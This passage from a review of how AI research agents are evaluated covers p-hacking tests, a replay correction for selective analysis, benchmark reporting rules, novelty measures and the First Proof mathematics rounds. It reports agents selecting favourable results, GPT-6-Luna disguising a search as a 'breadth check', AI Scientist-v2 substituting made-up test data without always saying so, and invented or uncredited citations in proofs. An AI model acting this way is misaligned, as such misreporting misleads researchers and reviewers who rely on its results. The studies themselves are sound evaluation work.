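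Liu measured how often agents claim to find a predictive pattern in data that have none. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to decide whether its forecast would beat the historical average. In 110 datasets without any real predictor, the four agents claimed that it would in 16% to 44% of cases. A conventional regression test that corrected for multiple testing gave a false positive in 8%.

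The instructions had not included a standard of evidence. Liu then added a sentence instructing three of the agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried.

| Agent | False positives without the rule | False positives with it | Real predictors detected without the rule | Real predictors detected with it |
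|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule worked well for Opus 5.5. A conventional test with a similar false-positive rate would have detected about 39% of the real predictors, slightly fewer than Opus did. But Sol and Terra became more cautious than the evidence required. A test with a false-positive rate of only 1% would have detected about 25% of the real predictors, far more than either agent did.

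### Detecting and correcting an agent's selection

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid relying on the agent's caution. An agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of its earlier work, so they test whether it chooses the same analysis when the data make that analysis look less impressive. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, chooses an analysis, reports its p-value and saves the code.
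2. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the dataset and run the saved code on each. A sample is "favourable" if its p-value is no higher than the original one.
3. They start the agent afresh, with the original prompt, on favourable and unfavourable samples.
4. They record how often it chooses the same analysis in each group. Two analyses count as the same if they use the same statistical model and test the same hypothesis, even if the code differs.

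If the results did not influence the agent's choice, it should choose the analysis equally often in both groups. Let *p* be the original p-value, *a* the share of favourable samples on which the agent chooses the same analysis, and *b* the share of unfavourable ones. Then

selection multiplier = a / (p × a + (1 - p) × b)

corrected p-value = p × selection multiplier

The denominator estimates how often the agent would choose this analysis overall if there were no effect. In that case, a fraction *p* of new datasets would be favourable, because a valid p-value falls below any threshold with a probability equal to that threshold. If *a* and *b* are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value does not change. If the agent never chooses the analysis on unfavourable samples, *b* is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

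The researchers applied this to a well-known economics dataset on fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, and Pennsylvania, which did not. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. In the repeated runs, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable samples and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier is 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072), or about 1.72, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of repeated runs, its upper bound is 0.052, so the finding no longer clearly meets the 5% standard.

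The researchers also simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, to see how often agents report false findings. They asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose among outcomes, follow-up dates and groups of participants. The table compares the models in these simulations and on the minimum-wage data.

| Model | False findings in simulated trials | Minimum-wage multiplier | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
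|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | not tested | 1.79 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 1.98 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | not tested | – | – |

Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection on the minimum-wage data, and in 97% of its repeated runs it did not lead with the most compelling result. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but its multiplier stayed at about 1 even when the researchers disguised the data. In the simulated trials, however, it reported a significant finding 74% of the time. A model's restraint in one setting is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

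In simulations with GPT-6-Luna, using 640 repeated runs per dataset, the correction reduced false findings from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three real studies, in which the researchers had made sure that the treatment had no effect, it reduced them from 97.1% to 5.9%. However, the corrected test misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the employment programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found a significant result in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the test chosen in advance. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%.

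A finding that an agent picked from several can also survive correction. In a further test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna wrote a brief for a group that favoured more immigration. It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed. It had tried six outcomes and picked the one with the clearest estimate, but described the search in its log as a "breadth check". The multiplier of 2.42 raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The result's m-value was 0.23, so it was not unusual among the analyses other agents had considered, and the m-value alone would not have revealed the selection.

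Agents often correct for multiple tests themselves, but not reliably. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In repeated runs on smaller samples, it counted from 6 to 194 tests, so the correction depended heavily on which analysis path it happened to take. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, but none of the models returned the corrected value as its main p-value, and only 7% to 25% of reports gave the corrected value in the opening.

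The replay method needs many runs, such as about 3,000 for the minimum-wage result with GPT-6-Luna. If the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice, there may be nothing to estimate, as happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials. The method also assumes that the agent selects in a similar way on smaller samples, that it describes its analysis accurately, and that the data did not influence the researcher's prompt. It corrects only for selection, not for flaws in the data such as the batch effect in the kidney example.

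### Four failures that a finished paper can hide

A research system can select among results even when nobody asks for a compelling one. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 for four failures that are hard to see in a finished paper. They invented a task that the models could not have seen in training, which was to build a classifier that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

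Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets and could see the best previous score on each. The datasets differed in difficulty, but the systems could not tell this from the names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist-v2 preferred easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the previous scores and 18% when it could not.

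To test for data leakage, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, which limits a classifier that hasn't seen the test labels to about 80% or 70% accuracy. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used those labels. They found no cases of this, but AI Scientist-v2 reported at least 97% accuracy in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the test data with a subset or with data it had made up, and it did not always mention this in its papers.

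To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the test data so that one would look better. Neither system consistently chose the one that looked better. Agent Laboratory followed the order in the instructions. When one measure in particular was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs. AI Scientist-v2 often substituted its own measures.

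Machine-learning researchers normally use validation data to choose between models and keep the test data for a final check. To test for selection after the fact, Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and recorded which one it chose to take forward. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked again. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times.

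| System | Chose the experiment with the best validation result: before, after reversal | Chose the one with the worst: before, after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, 43.5% | 1%, 10% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 82%, 31.5% | 0%, 49% |

Both systems therefore used the test scores to select results, which inflates their reported scores. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on a test of 1,000 examples are independent. The highest-scoring model will score about 81.5% on average, even though it is no better than the others.

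The researchers then had an AI judge look for these failures in 200 projects per failure type, half of which contained the failure. The judge was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows which data the system used.

Even with the full record, the judge flagged 30% of the sound projects and missed 22% of the flawed ones. If one project in ten had a given failure, only about 23% of the projects it flagged would have it. The judge was a small 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers had inserted some of the failures themselves, so these rates may not apply to current auditors or to naturally occurring errors. Logs and code should still help as auditors improve, since even a perfect reader can't detect nine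 failed experiments from a paper that omits them.

### How reporting rules change a score

A complete set of runs can still produce different scores, depending on how a pass is defined. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) rescored archived results without rerunning any agents. On MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, 34.2% of submissions passed if they had to beat the median competitor, but only 13.3% passed if they had to earn a gold medal. Both are correct pass rates, so a reader who isn't told the threshold can't tell which one is being reported, and might mistake the difference for progress from one agent to another.

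The effect was largest for complex tasks. On two simpler benchmarks of coding and science questions, different ways of extracting answers changed scores by at most one percentage point. On τ-bench, where agents use tools to serve customers, the choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Failed runs can also make success rates ambiguous. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, gives a wrong answer in 20 and crashes in 20, its success rate is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training or evaluating agents and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score.

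Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each result. The card contains a record of every run, including the agent's actions, what its tools returned, the timing and any failures. It also includes the scoring rule and a list of what that rule left out. Other researchers can then apply a different rule or ask a new question. In one public archive, for example, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the answers graders had judged safe based on the text came with forbidden tool calls.

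A rollout card does not stop a developer from leaving out entire runs. To prevent that, someone would have to register the planned number of runs before the first one starts and then account for each one.

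## Measuring novelty

A reproducible finding may not be new. To check whether it is, evaluators ask experts to rate its novelty, search for earlier work, measure how far its method is from known methods, or start with a problem recorded as unsolved. These measures can disagree because each compares the finding with something different: what experts remember, what a search returns, a short list of known solutions, or someone's record of open problems.

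### Expert ratings

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to write one research idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, which included bias, coding and mathematics. All the ideas followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a single style. In a small check after this rewriting, experts could not tell the AI ideas from the human ones. In the main test, 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

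The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference remained statistically significant when the researchers averaged the scores by idea or compared them within each reviewer. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that gap could be due to chance.

The comparison was uneven because the agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted its top-ranked ones, whereas 37 of the 49 people thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, which may have made them look more developed. The reviewers agreed little with one another. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers of finished papers at the NeurIPS conference reached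 66% on the same measure.

An idea can sound new because nobody has worked out the details. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the earlier study, 19 human and 24 AI. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

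| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures but ended lower on all four, and their scores fell significantly more. However, the final differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

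Carrying out an idea doesn't change which papers came before it, so the AI ideas' novelty score probably fell because the original scores partly measured how promising an idea sounded. In the 2024 study, novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.72. New papers published in the meantime are a less likely explanation, because they could also have affected the human ideas, which kept their score. The 24 AI ideas were not a lucky selection either, since their original average of 5.78 was close to the full set's 5.62.

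Both studies are now dated, since they describe a 2024 model, and they cover only one narrow field. The later study reused the earlier one's ideas and ratings, so it is not an independent replication. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead examines whether AI ideas as a group are distributed like the ideas in published human papers. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the blinded ratings with a current agent.

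Rating ideas one at a time also misses repetition, because a reviewer who sees a single proposal can't know that the agent would write nearly the same one for the next user. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on each topic were distinct, and the rest closely resembled earlier ones.

### Searching for earlier work

Failing to find earlier work is stronger evidence of novelty when the search was thorough. In 80 of the 298 reviews in the 2024 study, reviewers linked to an earlier paper to explain why an idea was not novel. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts the sole task of finding the sources of methods in AI-written research documents, and told them to assume the methods had been copied.

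The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a cheaper version of Si and colleagues' agent, four examples that the agent's developers had published, and ten papers by an early version of The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi contacted the earlier papers' authors.

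Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%), including two of the four published examples from Si and colleagues. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors in another six cases, and counting these raises the share to 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

AI wrote all 50 documents, so the study can't show whether experts with the same instructions would find less copying in human proposals. It also can't fully separate copying from reinvention. The experts considered only papers that had appeared by the model's training cutoff, so the model may have read them, but it could have reached some of the methods independently. Either way, the methods are not new to the literature.

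Every document with a confirmed score of 5 had passed an automated check for earlier work. In Si and colleagues' agent, this check collected up to 100 papers, narrowed them down to the ten most relevant, and had a language model compare each one with the proposal. The check removed only about 1% of proposals. If 24 of every 100 proposals had an uncredited source and the check caught one of them, 23 of the 99 that passed would still have one, so passing would be almost no evidence of novelty. A check that caught 20 of the 24 would leave four such proposals among the 80 that passed, or 5%.

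Newer tools search more widely. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searches papers, web pages and code repositories, and adds synonyms to each query because research communities often use different names for the same concept. In the kidney example, synonyms might have turned up the older paper, which used a former name for the gene. The tool compares an idea only with material from before the idea's date, so later work doesn't count against it. Five AI reviewers with different simulated backgrounds then score the idea's novelty and four other qualities.

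For papers submitted to two 2025 conferences, InnoEval predicted which of three decisions each paper received with 74% accuracy, compared with 62% for the next best system. But conferences reject some original papers and accept some that are only slightly new, so this result doesn't show how often InnoEval finds an idea's existing source. Testing that requires ideas whose sources are known. Gupta and Pruthi built such a test by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, and found the detectors available at the time inadequate.

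### Distance from known methods

*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores how new a method is separately from how much it improves on earlier solutions, because either can occur without the other. The benchmark contains 18 engineering and scientific tasks with known solutions that may still be improved.

For an agent's solution *s*, let C(s) be 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it is not. V(s) is its performance score, V\* is the best score among the known solutions, and D(s, h) is the distance between *s* and a known solution *h*. Then

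performance gain G(s) = V(s) - V\*

novelty N(s) = C(s) × the smallest D(s, h) among all known solutions

A solution's novelty is its distance from the nearest known method, so it has to differ from every known method to count as novel. To measure distance, one AI system summarises each method, and GPT-5 rates how much two methods differ on each of six aspects, from 0 to 4. The distance is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A solution that gets 20 of the 24 possible points against its nearest known method therefore has a novelty of 83.33.

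CodeAct, an agent running on DeepSeek-v3.1, produced nearly opposite results on two tasks. One was to classify images of cells, and the other was to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible.

| Task | Best known score | Agent's score | Performance gain | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell images | 99.76 | 0.09 | -99.67 | 83.33 |
| Circle packing | 2.635 | 2.627 | -0.008 | 25.00 |

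The cell-image program was unlike any known solution and almost completely useless, but it was valid because C(s) checks only that a solution runs and meets the task's formal requirements. The circle packing was almost as good as the best known one but used a method close to an existing one. Zhang and colleagues count neither as innovation, because they require either a better result or a different method that performs about as well. None of the three agents they tested, which used models from 2025, beat the best known solution on any of the ten main tasks.

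The novelty score is the distance from a solution to the nearest known solution on a list, so it depends heavily on what the list includes. The ten main tasks have between two and five known solutions each. If a solution scores 80 and someone then adds a forgotten paper at distance 10, the score drops to 10, although the solution is the same. Adding known solutions can lower the score but never raise it, so a score from a short list is an upper limit on the score a more complete list would give.

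An agent can also raise its novelty score without having better ideas. In the circle task, novelty scores rose when Zhang and colleagues increased the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. When they told an agent to prioritise innovation on three tasks, its novelty scores rose but its performance fell. Conversely, a small change to a known method would score low even if it was the step that everyone else had missed.

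### Problems recorded as open

Any correct solution to an unsolved problem is new to the literature, even if its method is familiar, but it is hard to know that a problem is unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects on a website where "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

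Finding those papers usefully corrected the record, but it was a success at literature search. People had been making similar corrections for some time. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some had been solved years earlier. Bloom also expected that modern techniques could settle many of the more obscure problems. Some may have remained open because few people had tried them, so a solution can be new without being difficult to find.

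Other lists have the same weakness. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which uses language models to rank problems by importance, has separately dated status notes for only 148 of its 500 entries and warns that it is not a fresh review of the literature. Epoch AI, a research organisation, chose the problems in its FrontierMath: Open Problems benchmark so that a program can check any proposed solution. Such a program can establish that a solution is correct, but not whether it has been published before. A forgotten solution is much less likely for a famous problem, because many specialists would have looked for one.

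A new result can come from a method that is not very original. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) assesses the originality of leading results separately from their significance. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had not previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented but doubt that the approach is very original. OpenAI's paper proves a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after unwanted ones are filtered out, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

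The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). He still called the solutions deeply creative, because the technique appeared where he had not expected it. A distance score that compared only techniques might rate such a solution low.

Other papers in the release seem to take a new route. One concerns whether an algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The question had remained open because the expected proof required defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a form that nobody could find. OpenAI's solution avoids that step. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the 372 papers as containing clever new ideas that mathematicians have yet to understand. If so, judgments of the papers' originality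 may change as people read them.

### Few new concepts, many solved problems

Two bodies of evidence from late 2026 seem to conflict. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware and budgets and set the research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents posted their output to a shared server, reviewed one another's work and talked in chat rooms they had created. Most of their experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

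The agents' largest research thread was continual learning, which aims to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared the 125 core agent studies on it with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. The human papers also more often presented a fix that beat the strongest existing method (76% versus 11%). Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves, without proposing a solution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer novel concepts.

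In mathematics, by contrast, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. Counterexamples, which refute a conjecture with a single case, were a minority of AI's results. They made up 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, according to Leech and colleagues.

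Fujimura distinguishes three decisions in a research project: which area to work in, which question to ask, and which results to show. People and agents divided these decisions differently in the two cases.

| | Continual-learning studies | Open problems in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area | people | people |
| Who chose the question | agents | people, often decades earlier |
| Which results count | all 125 core studies | solved problems, however many attempts failed |
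| What counts as new | a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | a solution to the problem |

The choice of results explains part of the contrast. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced papers on 372 of them, about 9%. The 20% rate for continual learning is higher, but the two rates are not comparable because solving a well-known problem is usually a greater achievement than introducing a new metric.

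Selection also affects the comparison between agents and people. The human papers had passed peer review, which favours new contributions, but the agent studies had not. Suppose a conference accepted a quarter of the 125 agent studies, or 31, including all 25 that introduced something new. About 81% of the accepted studies would then be novel, close to the human figure of 90%. Real reviewers are much less reliable, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain a lot of it.

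Another comparison in the experiment avoided most of this problem. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints, which don't have to pass peer review. The human preprints scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. This small gap fits the selection explanation, but it is weak evidence because it relies on AI ratings. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites earlier work that found AI reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do, and text-only AI judges failed a basic sanity check in the 936-agent experiment.

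The two kinds of work also reward different skills. An agent with a precise mathematical problem knows what a solution has to achieve and can often check its progress formally. In continual learning, an agent can complete a careful study without inventing anything. The experiment gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, which encourages honesty but doesn't push agents to find a fix. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early high-scoring approach instead of exploring others.

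Who chose the question probably matters too. People have judged for decades that a famous open problem is worth solving, so the agent only has to solve it. An agent that picks its own question also has to recognise what would be new and useful. But the continual-learning comparison suggests that agents face other obstacles too, because even where agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

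Fujimura's 13 development runs show how strongly an agent's questions can depend on a few words from a person. When the instructions set the field as computer science, seven of the 15 candidate questions in one run concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. These topics resembled the storage and computing limits that the instructions placed on the agent. Seven of that run's candidates matched candidates from the previous run, although neither run could see the other. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that open data could help with. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidates concerned such problems, and none matched a candidate from the two previous runs.

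Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so these runs don't isolate the effect of that sentence. A direct test would give the same agents two sets of machine learning tasks, one of open questions chosen by researchers and one of questions the agents chose themselves. Experts could then look for new concepts in the resulting papers without knowing who chose each question.

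## Questions whose answers are known but unpublished

When a researcher has solved a question but not yet published the answer, the agent cannot have seen that answer in training and cannot find it on the web. The researcher can compare the agent's answer with their own and, knowing which steps are hard and which tempting approaches fail, can also grade an answer that differs from it. By contrast, a problem recorded as open may have a forgotten solution, and if it really is open, graders have no correct answer for comparison.

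An unpublished answer is hidden from the agent, but the method may not be, because a published paper may contain a very similar argument. The protection is also temporary, because a company may keep a copy of any question typed into its model, and later models can learn the answers once the organisers publish them. Every round therefore needs new questions, and a typical mathematician creates and answers only a few suitable ones a year, according to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026).

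### First Proof's trial round

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research in fields such as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less. The mathematicians put encrypted answers online, invited anyone to try the questions with AI, and released the answers about a week later.

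Abouzaid and colleagues did not consider their ten questions a benchmark, because the set was too small and had no grading scheme. A question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so an expert has to read each answer.

Participants ran their own systems, and people discussed online which solutions were correct. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it could be hard to tell how much the AI had done alone. OpenAI described its attempt as having "limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, according to a company statement quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. The project's rules prohibited such help, but nobody enforced them. Recognising a promising strategy is part of solving a research problem,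 so OpenAI's result did not show what its model could do by itself.

### The second batch

For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, took control of both the testing and the grading:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They also wrote down in advance what was new in each proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find.
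2. They tried the problems on several AI models whose providers kept no data, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems because the answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set.
3. The organisers ran four AI systems on their own cloud servers. Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. The organisers accepted only systems built on public models, and published the code and logs.
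4. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three specialists refereed each solution.

The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A mathematical error was minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if its citations were bad. The animal names made comparisons between systems fairer, but they did not remove any general prejudice for or against AI, because the referees knew that AI had written the solutions.

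The results came out on June 10, 2026:

| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because of server errors, and timeouts may have corrupted parts of Momus's run. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven" because some solutions were borderline between minor and major revisions.

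How long a problem had taken people did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. The work behind Problem 6, on lattices, took its two authors four to five months. ChatGPT solved the problem for $11, and the referees rated its solution essentially flawless. Problem 4, in geometry, had taken one mathematician about two weeks of part-time work, but no system came close to solving it, even though ProofCouncil spent $951 on it.

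Problem 2 shows why an unpublished answer does not guarantee an original solution. It was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz, the problem's author, had published in 2025. Three systems passed, all by adapting the published proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line and reused its labels without citing it, which would probably have led a journal to reject a human author's paper.

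Problem 3 shows why the graders had to be experts. Suppose several weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability *p*. For which *p* is the total of the included weights at least *p* with probability at least *p*? The people who set the problem had proved only that this bound holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values, and found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees judged this correct and new, but a program that compared it with the setters' answer would have marked it wrong.

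### Checking the solutions

Thirty specialists were available to grade 39 solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. Scientific American reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, and quotes the organiser Lauren Williams calling the grading of AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

One reason was that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest one. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contained no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. In Problem 5, about a randomly changing system, ChatGPT used a published result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

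Other gaps were hard to classify. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 depended on a claim it described as known. It cited two papers, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

Formal proof checking can do much of this work, but many AI proofs are still released without it. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October had a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

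### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems between October 2 and 5, 2026. The known proofs were up to 12 pages long. As First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains, referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness ran from -1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Declining to answer scored zero, so a system could do better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results:

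| System | Main model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (five problems declined) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem received at least one correct solution. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's $1,888, both less than in June. MerLean got fewer problems right than Astra did alone, so a more elaborate harness does not always help. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

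First Proof describes ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model as each solving two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's increase seems to count as solved the problem it lost to server errors. The problems and the grading scale also changed, and a rise from five to seven out of ten could easily be due to chance. The scores are consistent with rapid progress but are weak evidence of how rapid it was.

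First Proof measures how reliably public models solve smaller research problems, because it gives them one try at each problem and reports every failure. It doesn't show the hardest problems AI can solve. By the end of November, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had solved far harder problems than those in First Proof, including the Riemann hypothesis. The next round of First Proof is due in January 2027.

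### Shadow evaluations

A proof is easier to grade than most research, because experts can usually agree on whether it is correct. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whole research projects using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission.

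They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, Personas, examines whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second, TabPFN, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is a detector that warns when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without access to the correct answers.

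For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for GPUs, and web access. It could get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. People intervened three times, to repair a fault in the harness, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

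The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, thought this might be circular. He also thought the agent had picked its five main traits by hand, and noted that the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. He did find it significant that models trained to imitate the style of a misaligned model did not start giving seriously harmful answers.

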